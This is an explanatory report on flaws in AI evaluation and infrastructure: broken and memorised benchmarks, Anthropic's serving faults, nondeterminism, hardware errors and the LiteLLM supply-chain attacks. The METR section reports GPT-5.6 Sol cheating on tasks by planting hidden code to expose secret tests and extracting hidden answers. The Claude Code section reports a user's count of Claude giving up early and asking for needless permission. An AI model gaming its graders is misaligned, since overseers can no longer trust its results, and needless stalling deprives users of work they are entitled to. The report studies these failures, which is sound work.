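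The 12 projects, their bug fixes and their release notes are public, so the test can end up in a model's training data without anyone putting it there on purpose. In pretraining, a model can lower its loss by memorising passages that occur often in that data.

To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. GPT-5 had the answers and could try different approaches. A second model judged how much the replies revealed, and for the strongest cases another check made sure that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. These results show that all three had been trained on some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not estimate how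 many points this added to their scores.

The effect on a score depends on how much of the test was in the model's training data and how much that helps. Suppose a model solves 60% of unfamiliar tasks and 95% of those in its training data. If a fifth of the test was in its training data, it will score 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%, seven points higher than it would on new tasks. A larger test from the same websites would not reveal the problem, because a similar share of it would be in the training data.

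### The benchmark that OpenAI recommended instead

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to use SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Using its questioning method, OpenAI had found fewer signs of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. Five months later, it withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken.

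An automated filter first checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In the first, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests several times, and a researcher made the final decision on each task. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task and formed an opinion before seeing the software's results. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

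By then the best pass rate on these tasks was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the agents' count, it must have passed at least 56. A broken task can therefore still be solvable. Some of the tests were too lenient and let incomplete fixes through. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of the set and the agents found it in 4.1%.

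Models may have passed other broken tasks by copying solutions. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

OpenAI has an interest in these audits, since a faulty test makes its models look worse than they are. But *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post by an outsider, reports a similar result. Its audit of the whole set found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguous instructions or overly strict tests. OpenAI's two counts come to roughly 23% and 25% when tasks with lenient tests are left out.

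### Errors in a private mathematics test

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, is mostly private, which makes it harder for the answers to get into training data. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems and reviewed one another's work. When Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed a second time, about 1 in 20 problems needed correction. Epoch AI compared this rate to the error rate in ImageNet.

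The real error rate was about eight times as high. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch then had humans review the problems and published a corrected set on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350, which is more than the first notice had suggested.

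Tier 4, the hardest part, had 50 problems. Epoch corrected 12 of them and removed seven. If right answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a mathematician who answered every problem correctly would have scored 62%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected version, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that week.

The errors may have gone unnoticed for longer because the problems were private and few people could read them. Even the public problems had few careful readers. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a reader pointed out that the first public sample problem made no sense as stated. Its author agreed and had it fixed.

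FrontierMath is less private for OpenAI, which paid for it and has most of the problems and solutions, though Epoch AI withholds some so that it can compare results. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is only mild evidence that access did not help, because Epoch had withheld just 20 Tier 4 problems, too few to reveal anything but a large effect.

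*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined a test of tax calculations whose answer key came from a program. The program left out a step that sets negative amounts to zero, and restoring it changed 27 of the 300 answers. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts re-examined 152 apparent model errors in three physics benchmarks built from public sources and attributed 148 of them to the benchmark or its grader.

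Corrections can introduce new errors. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) repaired a test of scientific programming, and an independent reviewer reproduced each fault and then tried to refute the fix. One small correction led to a redesign of the tests for six later parts of the same problem.

### Passing the test without doing the task

A model can also get credit by exploiting a weakness in the grading. This became a serious problem when METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task it would complete successfully half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it submitted trial solutions containing hidden code, which exposed information about the secret tests.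 In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

METR calculated the horizon in three ways. The second column of the table shows the result each way would give for an imaginary agent that attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate of the imaginary agent | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
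|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 20% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | 80% | over 270 hours | not reported |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos by the first method. The third method would put it far ahead of both. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

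METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants a working program, because a program that only fools the tests is no use to them. But the resulting figure of 11.3 hours may underestimate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success overestimates it. Leaving out the cheating attempts would be fair if the model cheated equally often on tasks it could and could not do, but there is no reason to expect that. Leaving them out also gave METR no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR adds that the prompt and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have changed all three estimates.

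METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

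### Whether the errors cancel out

It is tempting to think that a faulty test is still good enough for comparing models, since they all face the same faulty tasks. This is right if the faults affect every model equally. Let e be the share of tasks with faulty keys, s a model's success rate on the sound tasks and m the rate at which it gets credit on the faulty ones. Its score is (1 − e)s + em, so the difference between models A and B is

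(1 − e)(s_A − s_B) + e(m_A − m_B).

If m is the same for both models, the second term is zero, so the faults shrink the gap slightly but leave the better model ahead.

Wrong answer keys can change the ranking of two models if one matches the key's mistakes more often than the other. For example, a test might have 100 questions, ten of them with wrong answers in the key. Model A gets 81 of the other 90 questions right and model B gets 78. On the ten with wrong keys, A gives the true answer every time and gets no credit, while B gives the key's wrong answer five times, perhaps because it saw the key in training. A scores 81 and B scores 83, although A answered 91 questions correctly and B at most 83.

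On SWE-bench Verified, a three-point lead on the 418 sound tasks is about 13 tasks. A rival could overturn it by passing 14 more of the 82 faulty tasks than the leader, and GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that reviewers thought almost impossible. Similarly, when Northcutt and colleagues graded ImageNet models against corrected labels on the mislabelled pictures, smaller models often did better than larger ones, because the larger models had learned to reproduce consistent labelling mistakes.

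Wrong answer keys affect some tests more than others. When Epoch corrected FrontierMath, scores rose for all models and the rankings stayed similar, which supports the view that the errors mostly cancelled out. But an earlier repair of two Tier 4 problems affected scores unevenly. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 should have received credit for both problems at its "high" setting but for only one at "xhigh". Each problem was worth about two points.

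On the physics questions in a test called HLE, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 47.0%. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* reports that the scores rose to 78.7% and 75.7% after experts removed faulty questions and corrected the grading. These percentages fit a corrected set of 116 questions with four attempts at each, so the three-point gap is only 14 answers out of 464, which is too few to establish which model is better at physics.

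The rise of about 30 points in both scores is much less doubtful, and comparing the two models would not have revealed it. The score itself matters when a company asks whether a model has become capable enough to be dangerous. OpenAI tracks coding ability for that purpose under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model needs extra safeguards. If a faulty test lowers every model's score by the same amount, the ranking is still correct, but the company underestimates all of the models.

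## Software faults that degraded Claude in 2025 and 2026

Many users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers than usual for several weeks in August and September 2025, and again in March and April 2026. Both times, Anthropic traced the problem to the software around the models, not to the models' weights.

### Three overlapping faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) lists these faults:

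| Fault | Began | Ended | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Fix began September 4, reached all platforms by September 18 | Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted token probabilities | August 25 | August 28 (Opus), September 2 (Sonnet) | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler fault in token selection | August 25 or 26 | September 4 (Haiku), September 12 (Opus) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

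The misrouted requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could read a million tokens at once. Anthropic does not explain why these servers answered ordinary requests worse. At first, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to them. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers unintentionally sent many more short requests to the million-token servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

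About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up requests usually went there too. Some people therefore had a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. If every request had instead had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a person would have reached a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request after about 45 requests, and would probably have seen one bad answer among many good ones. The misrouting rate also depended on where customers bought access. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

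The corrupted probabilities came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimisation meant to speed up calculation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear in that context. Some people who asked questions in English got answers with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic does not say how many requests this fault or the compiler fault affected.

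### How the likeliest token went missing

To produce a token, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software sorts the tokens from most to least likely, keeps tokens from the top of the list until their probabilities add up to a limit, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws one of them at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely one.

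Claude is too large for one chip, so tens of chips or more share the work and must exchange data to sort the probabilities of possible next tokens. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero. Its engineers added a workaround and later traced the fault to a difference in numerical precision.

Computers store fractions with a fixed number of binary digits. Claude's next-token probabilities are in a 16-bit format called bf16, which uses one bit for the sign, eight for the scale of the number and seven for its leading digits. Between 0.25 and 0.5, bf16 can represent only multiples of 1/512, or about 0.002. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.4012 and another has 0.4009. The nearest multiple to both is 205/512, which is 0.400390625, so in bf16 they are equal. In the usual 32-bit format, the spacing in this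 range is about 0.00000003, so the first token still has the higher probability.

Anthropic's engineers write code that a compiler called XLA translates into instructions for the chip. The part of the TPU that handles these calculations works natively in 32 bits, and a default compiler setting allows XLA to convert some 16-bit operations to 32 bits for speed. As a result, some steps ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit. Either precision would have worked if every step had used it.

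A token can disappear when two steps use different numerical precision. In a simplified example, one step finds the highest probability using 32-bit numbers and gets 0.4012. The next step keeps every token whose probability is at least that high, but it uses 16-bit numbers, in which the two most likely tokens are both at about 0.4004. Both fall below 0.4012, so the step discards them.

In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed new token-selection code that fixed the mismatch. Its engineers believed they had removed the root cause, so they also took out the December workaround, which had been hiding a deeper fault in another operation, approximate top-k.

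Top-k finds the k most likely next tokens. An exact search of a large vocabulary spread over many chips used to be slow, so Anthropic used a faster approximate version. It was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens on the list, where they hardly matter. Because of the compiler fault, it sometimes returned completely wrong results and left out the most likely token. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.97 as the next word and the software leaves it out, the next word has to come from the alternatives, which together have a probability of 0.03.

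The fault appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). It also depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

Anthropic then switched to exact top-k and moved more of the calculation to 32-bit precision. Its engineers had found during the investigation that exact top-k was no longer prohibitively slow, so the risky approximation was saving little time.

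### Why the tests missed the 2025 faults

Before releasing a change to everyone, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers try the system by hand, and gave the change to a small group of users. The company says that its tests missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

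A benchmark could have done little to detect the routing fault in early August, when it affected 0.8% of requests. If half of the misrouted requests got a wrong answer that would otherwise have been right, the score would have fallen by only 0.4 percentage points. By Hoeffding's inequality, a test of 1,000 tasks has a margin of error of about 4.3 points, and reducing that to 0.4 would take about 115,000 tasks. At the 16% peak, the score would have fallen by eight points, which a modest test could detect, but only if its requests passed through the same routing as the public's.

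Users' complaints were also hard to interpret. Different faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, and Anthropic's privacy rules limit when its engineers can read conversations that users have not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers.

Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve the public. It also added a test for unexpected characters. Mike Hearn, an outside programmer quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, thought Anthropic appeared to lack something more basic, unit tests, which check one small piece of code against a known answer. A unit test that compared approximate with exact top-k at many batch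 sizes could have exposed the compiler fault without any benchmark, but it might also have missed the fault, which depended on the surrounding operations.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, describes problems in a different layer of software, which assembles the text that the model reads and sets its options. The problems affected Claude Code and two related products, but not customers who sent requests directly to the model through Anthropic's programming interface.

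On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "effort" from high to medium. This setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic knew from its tests that medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, but it misjudged how much users would mind the worse results. It notified users inside the program and made the setting easier to find, but most kept the default. Anthropic restored the high default on April 7.

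The change of March 26 contained an actual fault. A language model has no memory between requests, so Claude Code resends the conversation at every turn, including the model's earlier reasoning about why it edited a file or ran a command. Anthropic caches a processed copy to avoid repeating the work. The copy expires after an hour without activity, and the model then has to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic decided to remove old reasoning once at that point, so that resuming the session would take less processing.

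Its code removed the reasoning at every later turn as well, so once a session had been idle for an hour, Claude kept only its most recent block of reasoning for the rest of that session. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, the code removed even the reasoning for the current step. Claude had less and less record of why it had done things, and users saw it forget, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The removals also made the cached copies useless, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

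This fault got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so tests that ran without a pause could not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to detect. One affected message handling inside the company only, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on April 10. It later had its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the fault when given all the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

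On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's messages. The line limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, and several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt one at a time. In one evaluation, the added line lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%, and Anthropic withdrew it on April 20.

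A drop on one evaluation out of many can be chance, because enough results will include a bad one. Chance is less likely here because two models showed the same drop, but both were tested on the same evaluation, and Anthropic does not publish the size of the drop or its margin of error. Anthropic blames the line in combination with other changes to the prompt.

Anthropic now plans to test every change to the system prompt on each model with a broad set of evaluations. Changes that might reduce quality will reach users gradually, after a waiting period. More of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as the public, and its automated code reviewer will be given more of the surrounding code. Its 2025 promises mainly concerned the servers that run the models, so the 2026 problems don't show that those measures failed. In both years, though, users noticed the decline before Anthropic's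 tests detected it.

### How far the company's accounts can be checked

Anthropic wrote both postmortems and chose which figures to publish, and outsiders cannot inspect its servers or logs. Its early statements were also incomplete. On September 9, Anthropic reported in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that two faults had been resolved and that one of them, the routing fault, had ended on September 4. The postmortem eight days later described three faults and gave September 16 as the date the routing fix finished rolling out on Anthropic's own platform.

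The strongest outside evidence about 2026 comes from Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that she analysed over 6,800 coding sessions with nearly 235,000 tool uses. She found that cases in which Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for needless permission rose from none in early March to about ten a day afterwards. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that she also found Claude read fewer files before changing code from late February. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she had probably misread part of the data, because Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's full reasoning but had not reduced the reasoning itself.

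His objection applies to her estimate of how much Claude reasoned, but not to her counts of files read or tasks abandoned. Her dates are hard to reconcile with the postmortem, because the earliest change it describes took effect on March 4. Since early February, Anthropic had let Opus 4.6 decide how much to reason, and the postmortem does not discuss whether that mattered.

Figures from the security company Veracode are weaker evidence of the damage, though *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites them as a sign of it. Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These rates are nearly the same, and they compare different models rather than one model before and after the changes.

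Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and had made Claude worse to save it. The company denies this, though it told Nolan that demand had strained its infrastructure. Lowering Claude's effort does save computing, so it is impossible to tell from the public evidence what the main reason for that decision was. The reasoning fault does not fit the theory well, because it made the servers reprocess more text.

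Anthropic wrote in April that it never intentionally degrades its models. But Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it secretly limited some answers about language-model research to stop people from using Claude to develop other models. Anthropic withdrew the limits on June 10, after two days, and an executive admitted that hiding them had been wrong.

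### Why identical requests get different answers

Users also see answers vary when nothing has gone wrong. Most of this variation is deliberate, because the software draws tokens at random. Even at a temperature of zero, when it does not draw at random, the same question can get different answers.

The underlying reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real formats keep more digits, but the result still depends on the order of the additions, and a language model does an enormous number of additions for each token.

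The answer one person gets from a model can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, because the order in which a chip adds numbers changes with the batch size, the number of requests processed together. If a server has many requests, each processing unit on the chip can add up a whole sum alone. If it has few, the software splits each sum among several units to keep them busy, then adds the partial sums. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that a popular explanation, that the units work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. Multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on one graphics chip gave exactly the same result every time. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) gives an example of the batch size effect from code for attention, the step in which a model draws on earlier tokens. The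 program uses the batch size to calculate how many parts to split the work into.

The differences are tiny and usually don't change which token is most likely. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that when two tokens are nearly tied, such a difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the text may then diverge. Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by asking a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the model gave Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

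Both continuations are true, so a different answer is not necessarily worse. But variation makes faults harder to find, because an engineer who repeats a user's request and gets a good answer cannot tell whether the user's bad answer came from a fault or an unlucky near-tie.

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by rewriting the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch size. All 1,000 answers then matched. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how another team built the same approach into its serving software.

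Exact agreement also matters in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Usually one program runs the model to write the answers and another adjusts its weights, and their arithmetic differs slightly. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems without correcting for this difference, the reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the lab corrected for the difference or made the two programs produce identical numbers.

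Adding numbers in a fixed order gives identical answers only on the same kind of chip with the same software. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that successive generations of Nvidia's chips round differently inside their matrix units, in ways Nvidia has not officially documented. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so it aims for answers of equal quality rather than identical answers.

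### Silent hardware errors

A chip can also calculate wrongly without raising any alarm, which engineers call silent data corruption. The usual cause is a defect in the silicon. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical rate of one per million for random bit flips, such as those caused by cosmic rays. Meta does not say over what period it counted. At that rate, a cluster of 16,000 chips, the size Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model, would contain about 16 faulty ones.

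The damage depends on which bit is wrong. In bf16, an error in the last bit of 0.4004 turns it into 0.3984, which will seldom matter. An error in the highest bit of the scale turns it into a number above 10³⁸. Such huge values are fairly easy to notice. Invalid numbers are too, because they spread through later calculations until training stops. A moderately wrong value is worse for the developer because it is harder to notice. The chips combine their results at each training step, so the error enters the weights on all of them. Meta says training can then seem to progress for weeks or months without the model improving. If the faulty chip is serving a finished model, it can give wrong answers to thousands of people.

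Counts from real training runs are lower than one might expect from the device rate. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3. It also cites Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) attributes 1.4% of Llama 3's unexpected interruptions involving graphics chips to silent corruption. These figures include only detected errors, so the true numbers are probably higher.

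A faulty chip may fail only with certain data, at a certain temperature or voltage, or after months of wear, so testing it once before installation is not enough. Meta tests every machine thoroughly every 45 to 60 days. It also runs tests lasting from milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work, and these cover all its machines within days. In addition, it analyses software crashes for patterns that point to one processor.

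Another check is to repeat a calculation on a second chip and compare the results. *DiFR* (2025) notes that this is simple when the model, software and type of chip are the same and the order of additions is fixed, since any difference then reveals an error. The comparison could also expose deliberately altered software. Commercial services often mix software versions and chips, so the comparison has to allow for some harmless differences and will miss errors small enough to look like them.

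## Tampered packages and model files: the LiteLLM compromise

The software around a model can also fail because someone has tampered with it. On March 24, 2026, attackers released two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free Python library that lets a program use more than 100 language models through one interface. Companies also run it as a gateway, a server that passes their programs' requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers and stores the access keys for those accounts. Developers usually install LiteLLM from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public collection of Python software. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports 15 to 20 million installations in a normal week.

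### How the attackers gained the right to publish

LiteLLM's developers used an automated pipeline to test, scan and publish each version. The scanning step ran Trivy, a program that searches software for known security flaws. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, the attackers first published a malicious version of Trivy, which LiteLLM's pipeline automatically downloaded.

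*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describes three weaknesses that made the attack possible. The pipeline didn't specify which version of Trivy to use, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived publishing credentials. The scanner could therefore read credentials that only the publishing step needed. The attackers used the stolen PyPI credential to upload their versions directly, without changing LiteLLM's public source code.

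TeamPCP used the same method repeatedly, and each set of stolen credentials could give it access to another project. Datadog Security Labs traces the campaign through Trivy, the JavaScript package index npm and the security company Checkmarx before it reached LiteLLM. Three days later, the campaign reached Telnyx, a telephone software package.

### What the altered versions took, and who installed them

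In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the gateway program. Version 1.82.8, released 13 minutes later, added a file that ran whenever Python started, even for a program unrelated to LiteLLM. The code collected passwords, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and keys for logging in to other computers, then encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. On a cluster of servers managed together, it also tried to copy every stored secret and to install on each server a program that would let the attackers return.

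A bug in the malware led to its discovery. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that the malicious file started a new copy of Python, which ran the file again and started another copy, until the machine crashed. An engineer investigated with the help of Claude Code, and FutureSearch reported the package. Someone using the LiteLLM owner's account then closed the public bug report, and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion.

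Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, and *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) relays a count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads, while Snyk gives about three hours. PyPI's figures are the most credible because PyPI quarantined the package and received its first report 79 minutes after the upload.

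That is about 780 downloads a minute, a little under half the usual rate. PyPI infers from this that 40% to 50% of installations take whatever version is newest. Many of these people got LiteLLM only because another package depended on it. The malicious version reached FutureSearch through a plugin that depended on LiteLLM, and Willison's source found 2,337 packages that did so, 88% of which would have accepted a malicious version. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs, were not affected because the bundle used fixed versions.

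Downloads overstate the number of victims, since an automated system may download the same package many times a day. The stolen data gives another indication of how many there were. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive from the March attack to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. Finding a company's domain in the archive does not prove that anyone broke into its systems.

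### The second compromise

LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline after March. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists separate environments for testing and scanning, a separate repository for releases, short-lived publishing credentials and signed Docker images. On October 21, the new pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake on May 27, when a file in a public repository exposed the master key to an experimental LiteLLM system. The staff noticed, removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it. On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter the system and found a credential with full control of all of LiteLLM's code repositories. With it, the attacker stole two engineers' credentials and made the pipeline take its source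 code from "Berri-AI/litellm", a copy of the real "BerriAI/litellm" with malware added.

Publishing a release normally required approval from an account tied to one device in LiteLLM's office. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, because it wanted to publish fixes more often. The attacker started the release with one stolen credential and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang note that full control of the repositories would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

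The malicious package stayed on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes. This time the official Docker images contained the malware too. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Ankura (2026) found no established link to the March attack. LiteLLM remains popular, with about 97 million downloads in the 30 days to mid-November, according to pepy.tech's *litellm*.

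### Why AI software is exposed

AI programs often use many packages, and those packages depend on others. If a program relies on 200 packages, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a malicious release in a given year, the chance of at least one malicious release that year is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. In May 2026, attackers released a malicious version of the AI company Mistral's Python package along with more than 170 others. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service without using that package.

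A program that calls several models needs credentials for several paid services, and often for cloud storage and databases. Someone who steals these credentials can run expensive models on the victim's account.

Attackers can also tamper with model files. A file of weights should only need to contain numbers, but many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these instructions can call functions. An attacker who alters the file can therefore make it run a program as soon as somebody loads it, before the model has processed any input.

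PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, traditionally saved weights this way. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, its loader has by default accepted only a restricted set of instructions. Earlier versions offered a similar restriction as an option, but a flaw in it let malicious files run code. Scanning files for suspicious instructions helps, but it can miss malicious files. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported that Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, hosted two malicious models that its scanner had not flagged.

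The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing no instructions. Each file begins with a list giving the name, number format, shape and position of each of the model's tables of weights. The rest of the file is the weights themselves, which the loader copies into memory. But some models come with separate Python code that defines how to use the weights, and running that code carries the same danger. Safetensors also would not have stopped the LiteLLM malware, which arrived in a software library.

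### Pinned versions, checksums and signatures

A developer can pin a package by specifying the exact version to install. A lock file also records a checksum for every package. A common checksum, SHA-256, is a 256-bit number calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one character almost certainly gives a different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same number. The installer recalculates the checksum and rejects the file if it doesn't match the one in the lock file.

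Developers who kept LiteLLM pinned to an earlier version avoided both attacks. But a developer who created a lock file while a malicious version was available would have recorded the checksum of the malware, and the installer would then have accepted it every time. Pinning also keeps old security flaws in place until someone updates the version.

PyPI recommends waiting before installing new releases, for example by refusing any that are less than three days old. A three-day wait would have blocked all the malicious LiteLLM versions, which were gone within about three hours. But waiting can delay urgent security fixes unless the developer makes exceptions for them. It also depends on someone else finding the malware in the meantime, which in March happened partly because of a programming mistake.

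A digital signature is a value that a publisher calculates from a file using a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since the holder of the private key signed it. PyPI can also show that a release came from a project's usual pipeline. Checking for this in March could have exposed the malicious versions, because the attackers had bypassed the pipeline.

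In October, the signature was genuine, so checking it would not have revealed the malware. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the official source code for version 1.107.0 was clean, so reading it would not have helped either. But according to Help Net Security, the Docker image's build record listed its source as "Berri-AI/litellm", with an extra hyphen. An automatic check for the exact name could have caught this. In November, LiteLLM began signing releases without a stored key, which leaves no such key to steal, but a pipeline that builds from the wrong source can still sign the result.

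### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

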